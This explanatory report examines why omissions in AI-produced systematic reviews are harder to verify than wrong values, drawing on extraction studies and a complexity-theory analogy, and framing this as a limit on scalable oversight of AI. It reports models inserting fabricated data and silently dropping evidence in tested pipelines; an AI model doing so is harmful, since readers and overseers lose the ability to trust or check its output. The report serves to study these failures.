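# Why missing evidence costs more to verify than wrong evidence in machine-made reviews

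## How a machine-made review is built and where it can go wrong

A systematic review is a study that tries to find, select and combine all the research meeting stated criteria on one question, such as whether a particular drug lowers blood pressure. Doctors, regulators and guideline writers rely on these reviews because a single trial can mislead. A review in medicine typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, cite an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs for one review.

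Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. In a machine-made review, AI does most of the searching, screening, data extraction or synthesis. A checker, who may be a person or another model, then has to decide whether to trust the result. The checker can catch a misquoted number by comparing it with the cited paper. A missing trial is harder to catch because nothing in the review leads to it, so the checker can rule out such gaps only by searching again through the material that the review left out. The size of this difference in effort, and when it shrinks, matters to anyone who plans to supervise AI by checking its work.

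### From question to pooled result

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health research, arranges its standards for authors by stage, from searching for studies to synthesising their results. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 27-item reporting checklist in much the same order.

A review starts with a question and a set of eligibility criteria, which specify the patients, treatment, comparison and kinds of study to include. An eligible study is one that meets these criteria, whether or not the review finds it.

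The next step is to search databases. Reviewers break the question into concepts, list alternative words for each, and combine them into a query. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system of the same name that does this in the standard way. The system joins alternative words with OR and the required concepts with AND, then runs the query over titles and abstracts in PubMed and two other databases. The search returns records, which are database entries that each stand for one document and usually contain its title and abstract. One trial can produce several documents (a protocol, a conference abstract, a main paper, a later paper on side effects), so records usually outnumber studies.

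In screening, reviewers check those records against the criteria, first by title and abstract, then by reading the full text of those that remain. Screening takes more time than any other stage because a search broad enough to find most of the eligible studies also returns thousands of irrelevant ones.

For each paper that passes, reviewers fill in a table with the details and results they need, such as the number of people in each group, the average outcome, the spread around it, and the number who dropped out. This step is called data extraction. Reviewers also judge how far flaws in each study's design might have biased its result. If the results can be combined, reviewers then pool them in a meta-analysis, which is essentially a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

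AI systems now exist for every one of these stages, and some cover all of them. Older tools such as ASReview only rank records so that a human screener sees those most likely to be relevant first. ReviewPilot handles search, screening, fetching full papers and extraction, while otto-SR automates screening, extraction and bias assessment. AutoSynthesis (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) takes a question in ordinary language and returns a pooled estimate with a written report. LUMEN, another such pipeline, has a median cost of $22.65 per review, according to its developers (Cruz and colleagues). That figure presumably covers running the models but no human time, so comparing it with $141,000 overstates the saving. Even so, the cost of producing a review has fallen much faster than the cost of having a person check one.

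Cochrane still requires authors who use any tool based on a language model to either verify its output themselves or validate the tool within their own review, writes Ella Flemyng, its head of editorial policy, in *Right tool, right job*.

The running example is a hypothetical review whose search retrieves 10,000 records. Screening excludes 9,950 of them and leaves 50 trials. The software takes 20 data items from each trial, so the finished review reports 1,000 items. For simplicity, each trial has exactly one record.

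These round numbers are close to real ones. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) screened 3,071 unique records by hand and kept 19 studies, or 0.6%, compared with 0.5% in the example. For *SciLitBench* (2026), Zabaleta and Lin turned their own, larger review into a test for language models. The review began with 42,981 records, included 888 papers and recorded 16,777 data items, about 19 per paper.

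### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission is a wrong statement in the review. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) had three language models extract data from 58 trial papers. One of the mistakes was listing a control group as 32 people instead of 17. Including a study that fails the criteria is also an error of commission.

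An error of omission is something the review should contain but does not. Taherinezhad and colleagues asked their system whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages do. Human researchers had already published a meta-analysis of seven studies on this question, and the system's search missed one of them.

Psychologists who study automation use "omission error" and "commission error" differently from this report. They study automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's prompts in place of one's own vigilance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition from earlier work in which an omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the machine raised no alert, and a commission error happens when a person wrongly follows the machine's advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found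 that when prescribing software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without the software. In this report, an omission is always a gap in the review, not a lapse by the person using the software. The prescribing result still has some bearing on reviews, because a checker who reads a smooth, finished document gets no alert about what it lacks.

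### Four places where evidence is lost

Evidence can be left out at several stages in building a machine-made review, and the stage determines how much material a checker has to go through.

Some studies are in none of the databases that the reviewers searched. They may exist only as a thesis, a conference abstract, a preprint on a personal page or an entry in a trial register. Human reviews miss studies this way too. AutoSynthesis included a preprint from ResearchGate, a site where academics post their papers. The human meta-analysis did not include it because its authors had not searched there.

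Other studies are in a searched database, but the query misses them. A query that joins its concepts with AND drops any trial whose title and abstract omit one of the concepts or express it in a word the query doesn't include. This can exclude many studies and skew the set that remains. When Cruz and colleagues tested their system, PARIS, on chatbots in university teaching, the set of papers at first held only one study from before 2023. A check partway through the run prompted additions that raised that number to 19. Without the check, the review would have relied almost entirely on recent work. Cruz and colleagues also note that later stages cannot recover a record missed at retrieval, because screening and extraction only process what the search returned.

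Screening can also wrongly reject studies that the search retrieved. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with a newer model kept 13 of them. When the researchers reread those 13, they found that 11 were clearly off topic and 2 should have gone forward to a full reading. Nobody established whether those 2 were eligible. Zabaleta and Lin drew a random 500 from the 36,816 records that their models had rejected on title and abstract, and found 2 that belonged in the next stage. That rate of 0.4% implies roughly 150 such records among all those rejected, but the estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on two cases.

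A study can also be lost after its record passes the first screening, if nobody can obtain the paper. AutoSynthesis lost a second of the seven benchmark studies because it could not download the full text. This failure is fairly benign if the software logs it, as ReviewPilot does, because the checker then knows which paper to look for.

Finally, a review can include a paper and still leave out something the paper reports. In tests by Li and colleagues, missing fields made up 87.8% of all extraction errors, and wrong values made up 10.3%. Those tests date from April 2025 and used models that are now well behind the best. With the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* found that most faults were partly correct answers that lacked a minor detail, such as the range around an average. Models also miss information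 that is less clearly defined than a number. The strongest of the 22 openly downloadable models that Zabaleta and Lin tested recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that human annotators had marked in the papers, and 25% of the limitations.

Source links are of limited help in finding missing evidence. ReviewPilot labels an extracted field "verified" when it can locate at least one supporting quotation in the paper. As Xue and colleagues point out, this confirms that the quoted words are in the paper, but the paper may contain further values for the same field.

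| How the evidence is lost | What a checker must look through to find it | Amount in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| No searched database holds the study | Other databases, trial registers, preprint sites, theses, reference lists | No known limit |
| A searched database holds it, but the query misses it | Everything in that database that the query did not return | Millions of records, for a database the size of PubMed |
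| The search retrieves it, but screening wrongly rejects it | The excluded records, and the full papers behind the doubtful ones | 9,950 records |
| The review includes the paper, but extraction skips a data item | The full text of the included papers | 50 papers |

In practice, no checker reads a whole database. Checkers usually run a different query and see what it adds, which takes less work, but the new query can also miss studies.

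### Terms for measuring and supervising the work

Recall, which medical researchers often call sensitivity, is the share of all eligible studies (or data items) that the review captured, so omissions lower it. Precision is the share of what the review captured that is correct or eligible, so errors of commission lower it. In an example from Clark and colleagues, 10 relevant reports exist and a search returns 1,000 records that include 8 of them. Recall is 80%, precision is 0.8%, and someone has to read 125 records for each relevant one.

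To compute either figure, researchers need a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as true. For AutoSynthesis, this was the human meta-analysis, which included 7 studies. The software included 8 studies, 5 of which were among those 7, so its recall was 5 in 7 (71%) and its precision was 5 in 8 (63%). But two of the three extra studies were legitimate finds, the ResearchGate preprint and a study that came out after the human team had stopped searching. Counting them as correct raises precision to 7 in 8, which suggests how much a score can depend on gaps in the standard.

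Flemyng says there is no consensus on how much recall a screening tool needs. CESAR, a Cochrane project testing AI tools on roughly 15 review updates, will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the margin of error is below 95%.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too hard for people to judge unaided. One common approach gives the human supervisor a second model that criticises the first model's output. Machine-made reviews are a fair test of such methods, partly because they involve too much work for one person to redo. They are also a fair test because AI research systems often produce plausible output faster than they can show that it is right, as *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a survey of AI across the research process.

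Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty or accuracy between producing an answer and checking one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the gap in terms of search, where generating means finding a solution and verifying means testing a given candidate. On this account, anyone with a test could in principle generate a solution by trying candidates one after another, so the gap comes from the effort of searching. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions more accurately than they had produced them, though researchers dispute how far such results apply to other tasks.

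The definition assumes that the checker has a candidate to test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of language models listing acceptable answers, treats judging a given answer as verification and writing a complete list as generation from scratch. Deciding whether a particular trial belongs among the 50 is verification, the easier task. To find trials missing from the 50, a checker first has to come up with candidates.

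## Checking a reported number against its source

When a review states a number, the checker has something specific to test. Suppose the results table in the running example gives a standard deviation of 10 for the control group of one trial. The standard deviation measures how widely patients' results spread around the average. The checker looks up which paper the number came from, finds the table or sentence that reports the outcome, and compares the two numbers.

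A checker who finds the reported number in the source still has to confirm that it belongs where the review put it, because a trial report may print dozens of standard deviations for different groups, outcomes and dates. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that the wrong information the model inserted usually came from another part of the same paper. In several cases, the model gave the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. In two of the harder tasks, 21.6% of the wrong entries had the right pair of variables but attached a method, result or condition from a different analysis in the same paper.

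*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the check. It stores each extracted value with a page number and a supporting quotation. A separate verifier then reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the stored value. This order keeps the verifier from approving a number just because it appears somewhere on the page. On reports of prostate cancer trials, the verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, and the software could highlight a location on the page for 99.1%. Without such a pointer, the checker has to reread the paper to verify a single value.

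The total work is the number of reported items multiplied by the time each one takes. At an assumed one minute per item, checking the 1,000 items in the running example takes about 17 hours. If the search had returned 100,000 records instead of 10,000 but the review included the same 50 trials, the check would take just as long, because the work depends on the length of the review's tables and not on the size of the literature.

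*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of similar tools in materials science, says wrong entries are arguably worse than missing ones because they go unnoticed unless someone checks them independently. That is a fair warning for readers who trust a table without checking it, but those readers won't notice missing entries either. Independent checking also takes far less work when each entry has a page reference.

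### A standard error in the wrong column

Trials often measure the same outcome on different scales. To combine the results, reviewers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which gives a standardized mean difference. If a trial has 50 patients in each of two groups, averages that differ by 2 points, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the standardized mean difference is 2 / 10 = 0.20, which researchers usually regard as small.

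Many papers print the standard error instead, which measures how precisely the trial estimated a group's average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, here 10 / √50 = 1.41. If the software copies 1.41 into the column for standard deviations, the standardized difference becomes 2 / 1.41, which is also 1.41, and the treatment looks about seven times as effective as it was. With groups of equal size, this mistake always multiplies the effect by the square root of the number of patients per group.

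*Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists confusing the standard error with the standard deviation among the most common data entry errors. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius, 2022) reports this mistake in 9 of 20 highly cited meta-analyses on strength training. The true number may be higher, because five of the 20 did not publish their individual effect sizes and the researchers mostly checked only the largest effects in the others. In one trial, athletes' average squat rose from 123 kg to 148 kg. The reviewers divided that gain by the standard error, 1.7 kg, instead of the standard deviation, 7.7 kg, and so reported an effect of 14.1 instead of 3.1.

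In the worked example, the quickest way to catch the slip is to read the table's heading or footnote, which usually states whether the figure beside each average is a standard deviation or a standard error. If the label is missing, the checker can use the paper's significance test. With a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2, so a difference of 2 gives a p-value of about 0.32. With a standard deviation of 1.41, the same difference would be about seven standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be far below 0.001. If the paper reports 0.32, then 1.41 cannot be the standard deviation. The checker can recover the standard deviation by multiplying 1.41 by √50.

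Sometimes the checker can spot the problem before opening the paper. If other trials used the same scale and had standard deviations near 10, a value of 1.41 stands out. Kadlec and colleagues found that 60% of the standardized effects above 3.0 in their sample came from this mix-up. It is harder to spot in small trials. With nine patients per group, it would turn an effect of 0.20 into 0.60, which looks plausible, so the checker would need the paper to catch it.

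### People checking a model's extraction

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this kind of checking in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one team, which did not use AI, one person extracted the data and another verified it. In a second team, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the same data and a person verified the output. Adjudicators then compared the two sets without knowing which method had produced which answers. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

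The AI-assisted team had a recall of 89.4% and a reported precision of 99.2%, against 86.5% and 98.9% for the human-only team. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The slides of Gartlehner's 2025 talk, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, give the median times as 84 minutes for the AI-assisted team and 125 for the human-only team, and break the errors down by type.

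| Type of error | AI extraction verified by a person | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% of items | 6.5% of items |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The precision figures look too high beside this table, where misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values add up to 3.3% of all items in the AI-assisted column. The study probably counted most wrong values as failures of recall. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a similar study, counts an incorrectly extracted value as a false negative, and the published rates from Gartlehner and colleagues are consistent with that method. Under this report's definition of precision, the AI-assisted figure would be roughly 96%. Missed data is still the largest category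 for both teams.

These errors remained after a person had checked the model's work against the paper. The published figures do not include how many errors of each type the model made before that check, so readers cannot tell which type the checker caught more often. The figures may also understate the omissions. Adjudicators went back to the papers when the two teams disagreed, so an item that both teams missed would probably have passed as correct.

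The studies averaged 148 items each, so 84 minutes works out at about half a minute per item, including the time spent running the model. At that rate, the 1,000 items in the running example would take 9 or 10 hours. The time saved varied, and in the review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the AI-assisted team took longer than the human-only team, 85 minutes against 60.

Checking also compares well with doing the extraction twice. Gartlehner's slides list error rates from earlier studies of human reviewers. The rates were 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified that work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted everything independently. These ranges come from different studies, so small gaps between them mean little, but they suggest that verification reduces errors almost as much as a full second extraction.

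The six-review study used versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024. The protocol for the similar study, posted in June 2026 without results, describes a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. The study would also test whether the model can find and correct its own errors, which matters if another machine will do the checking.

### Data items missed inside an included paper

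Suppose the review's table has "not reported" where the number of dropouts should be. No quotation can support that entry, so the checker has to read the paper, and possibly its supplementary files, until they find the number or reach the end. This takes much longer than looking at a highlighted cell, but the checker knows which paper to read. At an assumed hour per paper, rereading all 50 papers in the running example would take 50 hours, about three times as long as checking the 1,000 stated items at a minute each. One reading can cover every gap in that paper's row, and the checker doesn't have to search the other 9,950 records.

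A "not reported" entry can mean that the trial's authors left something out or that the software missed it. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) had a small language model look for nine standard settings in papers on computer simulations of materials. In the 25 papers that an expert labeled, the model found only 67.3% of the settings that were reported. Anyone who assumed that a blank meant an unreported setting would have blamed the authors for many of the model's errors. In the study of a customized ChatGPT, the most common error was answering "not specified" when the paper contained the information.

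Ahuja and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the work needed to check blanks and disputed values. EviSearch has two programs extract the data separately, then sends a human reviewer the cells where they disagree and any values the verifier could not reproduce. This queue contained 15.6% of all cells. If the reviewer corrected every error in it, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%. Also correcting the cells that both programs had left empty would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but the reviewer would have to check 63.4% of all cells in total. The reviewer would therefore check almost four times as many cells for each percentage point gained from the blanks as for each point gained from the queue. Each blank probably takes longer to check too, since there is no stated value to look up.

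Machines also have difficulty confirming that something is absent. One variant of EviSearch dropped any value that the verifier could not reproduce, and 53% of the dropped values were correct. The verifier could not tell whether a value was missing from the page or it had failed to find it. The final version keeps such values and marks them for review. When it leaves a cell empty, it must list the pages it read and what they contain about that item, which gives the checker a starting point.

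Tests of extraction without a human checker often find high precision and poor recall. For the statistical results that a meta-analysis needs, Li and colleagues measured precision between 0.81 and 0.95, while recall ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and the instructions. Asking a model to review its own answer against the paper raised average recall by only 1.8 percentage points. Instructions that named the outcomes to look for raised it by 14.8 points and lowered precision by less than one point.

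Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Under the standard instructions, missing data accounted for 73% to 93% of the errors in extracting clinical outcomes, depending on the model. Tan and D'Souza found that as tasks required more details to match, recall fell to near zero before precision did. On their most demanding task, average recall was 0.45 for papers with up to five results and 0.32 for papers with more than 30. Their overall score for the same task was zero, which seems inconsistent with these averages, so the decline is more believable than the exact values.

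Omissions aren't always more common than incorrect values. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, incorrect extractions averaged 13.4% and missing ones 7.9%. Newer models also seem to miss less. *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* compared several models on the same 21 papers. GPT-4o left out 26% of the values, while the more recent Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 1% and got 3% wrong. Those papers describe molecules, though, and may be easier to read than trial reports. Newer models can also still miss a lot in some modes. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's Deep Research mode extracted only 11% of the outcomes on the reviewers' list.

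Running two models and comparing their answers is a cheap way to find some of these gaps. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young patients, at a total cost of $3.22. Both models were fully correct in 315 of 384 fields. At least one was fully correct in 339 fields (88%) according to the results table, although the abstract gives 95.1%. In 28 fields both answers were only partly correct, and the two models gave the same answer in nearly all of these, so a checker who looked only at disagreements would have missed them.

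### When a wrong statement is expensive to check

Some errors of commission take far more than a minute to check. If a fabricated value comes without a pointer to a place in the paper, for example, the checker has to read the whole paper to be sure the value isn't there. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that the model gave false information more often when a paper did not report the item. If the software has to cite a page, the checker can reject the value as unsupported after reading that page, though the correct value may still be elsewhere.

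Paywalls also make a reported number harder to check. Tan and D'Souza published their annotations and a list of the papers they had used, but copyright kept them from sharing the papers. Anyone who wants to repeat the check needs a subscription or has to obtain each paper separately. Paywalls matter less for the software's accuracy once someone has supplied the file. Oami and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between open-access and paywalled papers.

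Other values don't appear in the paper and have to be calculated. In an example from Gartlehner's slides, Claude reported 17 women (40.5%) in a trial's placebo group. The paper gave the size of the group and the percentage of men, and Claude worked out the rest by subtraction. To check the answer, a person has to find both inputs and repeat the calculation. In EviSearch, the highlighted region contained every number in 73% of numeric values and some of the numbers in another 9%. The remaining values were not printed on the cited page. The software can highlight the inputs to a calculation only if it recorded its arithmetic.

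Disputes over definitions can take longer still, because the paper may support both answers. In an earlier talk with the same title, Gartlehner (2024) described disagreements in which neither team had made a mistake. One team had extracted results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other had used only the patients who followed the treatment plan. The paper contained both sets of numbers, and the review's instructions had not specified which to use. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, reviewers checked whether papers shared their data. Adjudicators changed about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because of disagreement about what counted as sharing. Deciding whether a trial meets a review's eligibility criteria can be hard for the same reason. Even with the paper in hand, the checker may need a second opinion or a clearer rule to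 decide.

Even an easy check can fail if the checker has already seen the machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect on data extraction is probably smaller, because reading a mammogram takes more judgment than comparing two printed numbers. It may be strongest for derived or disputed values, which take more interpretation.

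People also skip checks. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average, even though most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Published reviews contained many unchecked numbers before language models arrived. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites an audit of 201 reviews of side effects, in which 66.8% of the meta-analyses had at least one extraction error.

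A human checker can reduce the influence of the machine's answer by working in the same order as EviSearch's verifier, reading the cited page and writing down a value before looking at the one in the table. This takes longer than comparing the two numbers directly because the checker has to extract the value again, but it still only requires reading one page of one known paper.

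## Why a list of studies cannot show that it is complete

A checker can test each study on the review's list much as they would a reported number, but that covers only one of the two claims a review makes about its list. Correctness means that every listed study is eligible. Completeness means that every eligible study is listed. Write L for the set of listed studies and E for the set of eligible ones. If ∀x stands for "for every study x", ∈ for "is in" and → for "if ... then", the claims are:

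- Correctness: ∀x (x ∈ L → x ∈ E)
- Completeness: ∀x (x ∈ E → x ∈ L)

A list of studies is correct if every study on it is eligible (100% precision) and complete if every eligible study is on it (100% recall). Neither property implies the other. If 52 eligible trials exist and the review lists 50 of them and nothing else, the list is correct but incomplete. If the review listed all 10,000 records from its search, and these included all 52 trials, the list would be complete but almost entirely incorrect.

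The claims that a list is correct and that it is complete are both about every study, but completeness takes more work to check. Any study that makes the list incorrect is on it, so a checker can test the 50 listed trials and stop. To find a study that makes the list incomplete, the checker has to search outside it, and nothing on the list shows where that search should end.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a framework for classifying ways of checking language models, gives an example from algebra. An AI system answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. The checking software substituted 2 into the problem and accepted the answer because it worked. It never tested 0 because the system had not proposed it. A different check, which solved the equation independently and compared the two sets of solutions, found the missing one. That check is possible because algebra can generate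 every solution to such an equation, whereas no similar method can list every trial of a blood pressure drug.

AI search agents also produce answers that are correct but incomplete. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions that required searching a fixed collection of 553 million documents. In one group of 71 questions, many of which had a set of items as the answer, Gemma 4 31B gave a correct but incomplete set for about 11, Qwen 3.5 9B for about 10, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol for about 2. Someone who checked only the items in those answers would have found no errors.

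### Confirming a missed trial and finding one

A witness is a concrete item that proves an error. For an incomplete review, the witness is a missed trial. Suppose a reader emails the checker a paper from a regional journal, reporting a trial that is not among the 50 included in the review. The checker reads the paper against the eligibility criteria, which takes about as long as any other eligibility check. If the trial qualifies, the review is incomplete, however careful the original search was.

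Reporting a missing trial can be as simple as sending an email, but finding the trial in the first place takes more work. Once found, it proves that the list is incomplete. A new search that finds nothing is less conclusive evidence that the list is complete, because it may miss the same trials as the old search. The review's search terms and counts of excluded records are useful evidence of how hard the reviewers looked, but they don't rule out a trial that those search terms would miss.

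### The comparison with NP and co-NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, has a precise version of this asymmetry for yes-or-no questions. A procedure counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a certificate or witness, that a computer can check efficiently, and to co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof.

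A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to decide whether any round trip through every place on a map fits within a given distance. A route that fits is a certificate for "yes", because anyone can check it by adding up the lengths of its legs. To establish "no", someone has to rule out every possible route, and nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would prove this for every map.

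Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route that was proved to be the shortest fourteen months after it was found. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69. They proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest on 20 May 2004. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, while checking the route's length was trivial by comparison.

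For a review, the matching question is whether an eligible trial exists outside the list. Any such trial is a certificate for "yes", just as a shorter route would be, while the list is complete only if the answer is "no".

The full name of NP, nondeterministic polynomial time, comes from an imaginary machine. Cuffaro and Hagar (2024) explain in *Notes to Quantum Computing* that this machine chooses a certificate from all the possible ones and then verifies it. The definition in effect lets the machine choose correctly whenever a correct choice exists. A person checking a review has to find the right certificate themselves, which takes most of the effort.

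Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP are different classes, which would mean that some "no" answers have no short certificate, but nobody has proved that the classes differ. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved efficiently. That question was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review.

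The comparison with reviews is only an analogy, partly because some claims of absence have short proofs. Calling a number prime, for example, means claiming that it has no divisors except 1 and itself. Computer scientists have known since the mid-1970s that every prime has a short proof that it is prime, and in 2002 three researchers in India found an efficient way to test whether a number is prime, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. Those methods rely on regularities in arithmetic, and collections of clinical trials have no comparable structure.

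The work of checking a database grows in proportion to the number of records, whereas the number of possible routes on a map grows far faster than the number of places. Reading 10,000 records is therefore an easy problem by the standards of complexity theory. It is difficult for a review because the literature is large and each record takes a person's time or a model's computing to read.

The map of Sweden contained everything needed to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, but a review's question and list of studies don't determine which trials researchers have run. No amount of computing on the question and the list alone could therefore settle whether the list is complete.

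### A perfect eligibility test is not enough

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* contains a formal result that fits reviews more closely. It concerns any list meant to contain every acceptable item from a larger pool of candidates. The reviewer of the list can test perfectly whether an item is acceptable, but only if they can name it. They can run fewer tests than there are unlisted candidates, and they have no known total or other guarantee of coverage. Under these assumptions, the reviewer can find every wrong item on the list but cannot certify that the list is complete.

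The part about wrong items is simple. In the running example, the checker tests the 50 included trials, and any ineligible ones fail.

For completeness, suppose the candidates are the 10,000 retrieved records, so 9,950 are unlisted, and the checker has time to test 9,949 of those. Every one turns out to be ineligible. Now imagine two possible worlds:

- In world A, the one untested record is also ineligible, so the list is complete.
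- In world B, the untested record is an eligible trial, so the list is incomplete.

The checker has received the same answers in both worlds. A cleverer order of questions would not have helped, because each question could depend only on earlier answers, which were also the same. Any rule that leads the checker to declare the list complete in world A also leads it to do so in world B, where the declaration is false. The checker can tell the worlds apart only by naming the untested record and testing it.

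The result is about certainty, though, and a sensible checker with one untested record left would be fairly confident. The argument matters more in practice when the untested part is large, or when the checker can't tell how large it is, as with trials that appear in no database.

According to the paper, its argument applies to people as much as to language models, and it shows only that a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing. A reviewer may still notice a gap by happening to think of a missing item, but one who suggests missing items may also add wrong ones.

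A checker who knows how many eligible studies exist can tell whether a list is complete. If there are exactly 52 eligible trials, a list of 50 eligible trials is missing two, and someone still has to find them. If there are exactly 50 and all 50 listed trials are eligible, the list is complete. But reliable totals are rare, because the purpose of a review is usually to find out which studies exist.

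Checking the listed trials repeatedly does not make the list more complete. Suppose a review lists 50 trials, 45 of them eligible, and the literature contains 60 eligible trials. Precision is 90% and recall is 75%. A perfect check removes the 5 ineligible trials, which raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 75%. Repeating the check changes neither figure. A less careful checker might also remove some eligible trials, which would lower recall.

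The researchers saw signs of this in a commercial system that wrote school test questions and answer keys. As the system criticised its own keys over several rounds, wrongly included answers became less common while omitted answers became more common. Among the answer-key errors that an automated grader later diagnosed, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. The ratio is only a rough guide, because when the grader rechecked open-ended questions of this kind, it repeated its "fail" verdict only 25% of the time.

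### Planted errors in word lists

The same paper tests how often language models notice wrong entries and missing ones. The researchers took 240 lists from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each list contained the words that fit a given definition and example sentence. The reviewing model saw the list intact, with two wrong words added, or with two correct words removed, and had to name any words to delete or add. An added word counted as caught if the model named it for deletion, and a removed word counted as recovered if the model named it as missing.

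One definition in the paper shows why missing items are harder to find than wrong ones. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet gives *archetype*, *original* and *pilot*. When a model wrote its own list for this definition, it included *copy* and *template*, which WordNet does not give, and left out *pilot*. A reviewer who reads the model's list can question *copy*, but nothing on the list shows that *pilot* is missing.

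The researchers ran this test on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They also tested GPT-5.1 on a second task with 114 short lists, where it was given all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter".

| Reviewing model | Task | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Words with a given meaning | 70.6% | 10.0% |
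| Qwen2.5-14B | Words with a given meaning | 86.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Words with a given meaning | 86.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Words with a given meaning | 85.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 visible words and a rule | 94.3% | 63.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that models caught extras 6 to 7 times as often as omissions, comes from the two smaller Qwen models. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest, the 72B model, partly because it suggested more words. On intact lists, it proposed an average of 5.46 additions that WordNet did not support, compared with 1.10 for the 7B model.

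GPT-5.1 also made many unnecessary changes. In the task with visible words, it proposed deletions for 64.0% of the intact lists and additions for 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the detection rates leaves +0.30 for extras and +0.09 for omissions. The margin of error for omissions ran from −0.01 to +0.20, so the model's general habit of adding words may explain all the missing words it recovered. In the task about meanings, the net figures were +0.20 for extras and −0.27 for omissions.

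The net figures probably understate performance. A detection had to name a planted word, while a false alarm seems to have been any unneeded change, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so some "false" additions in the meanings task may have been right. Neither problem explains why the net figures were so much better for extras than for omissions on the visible lists, where a rule decided every case.

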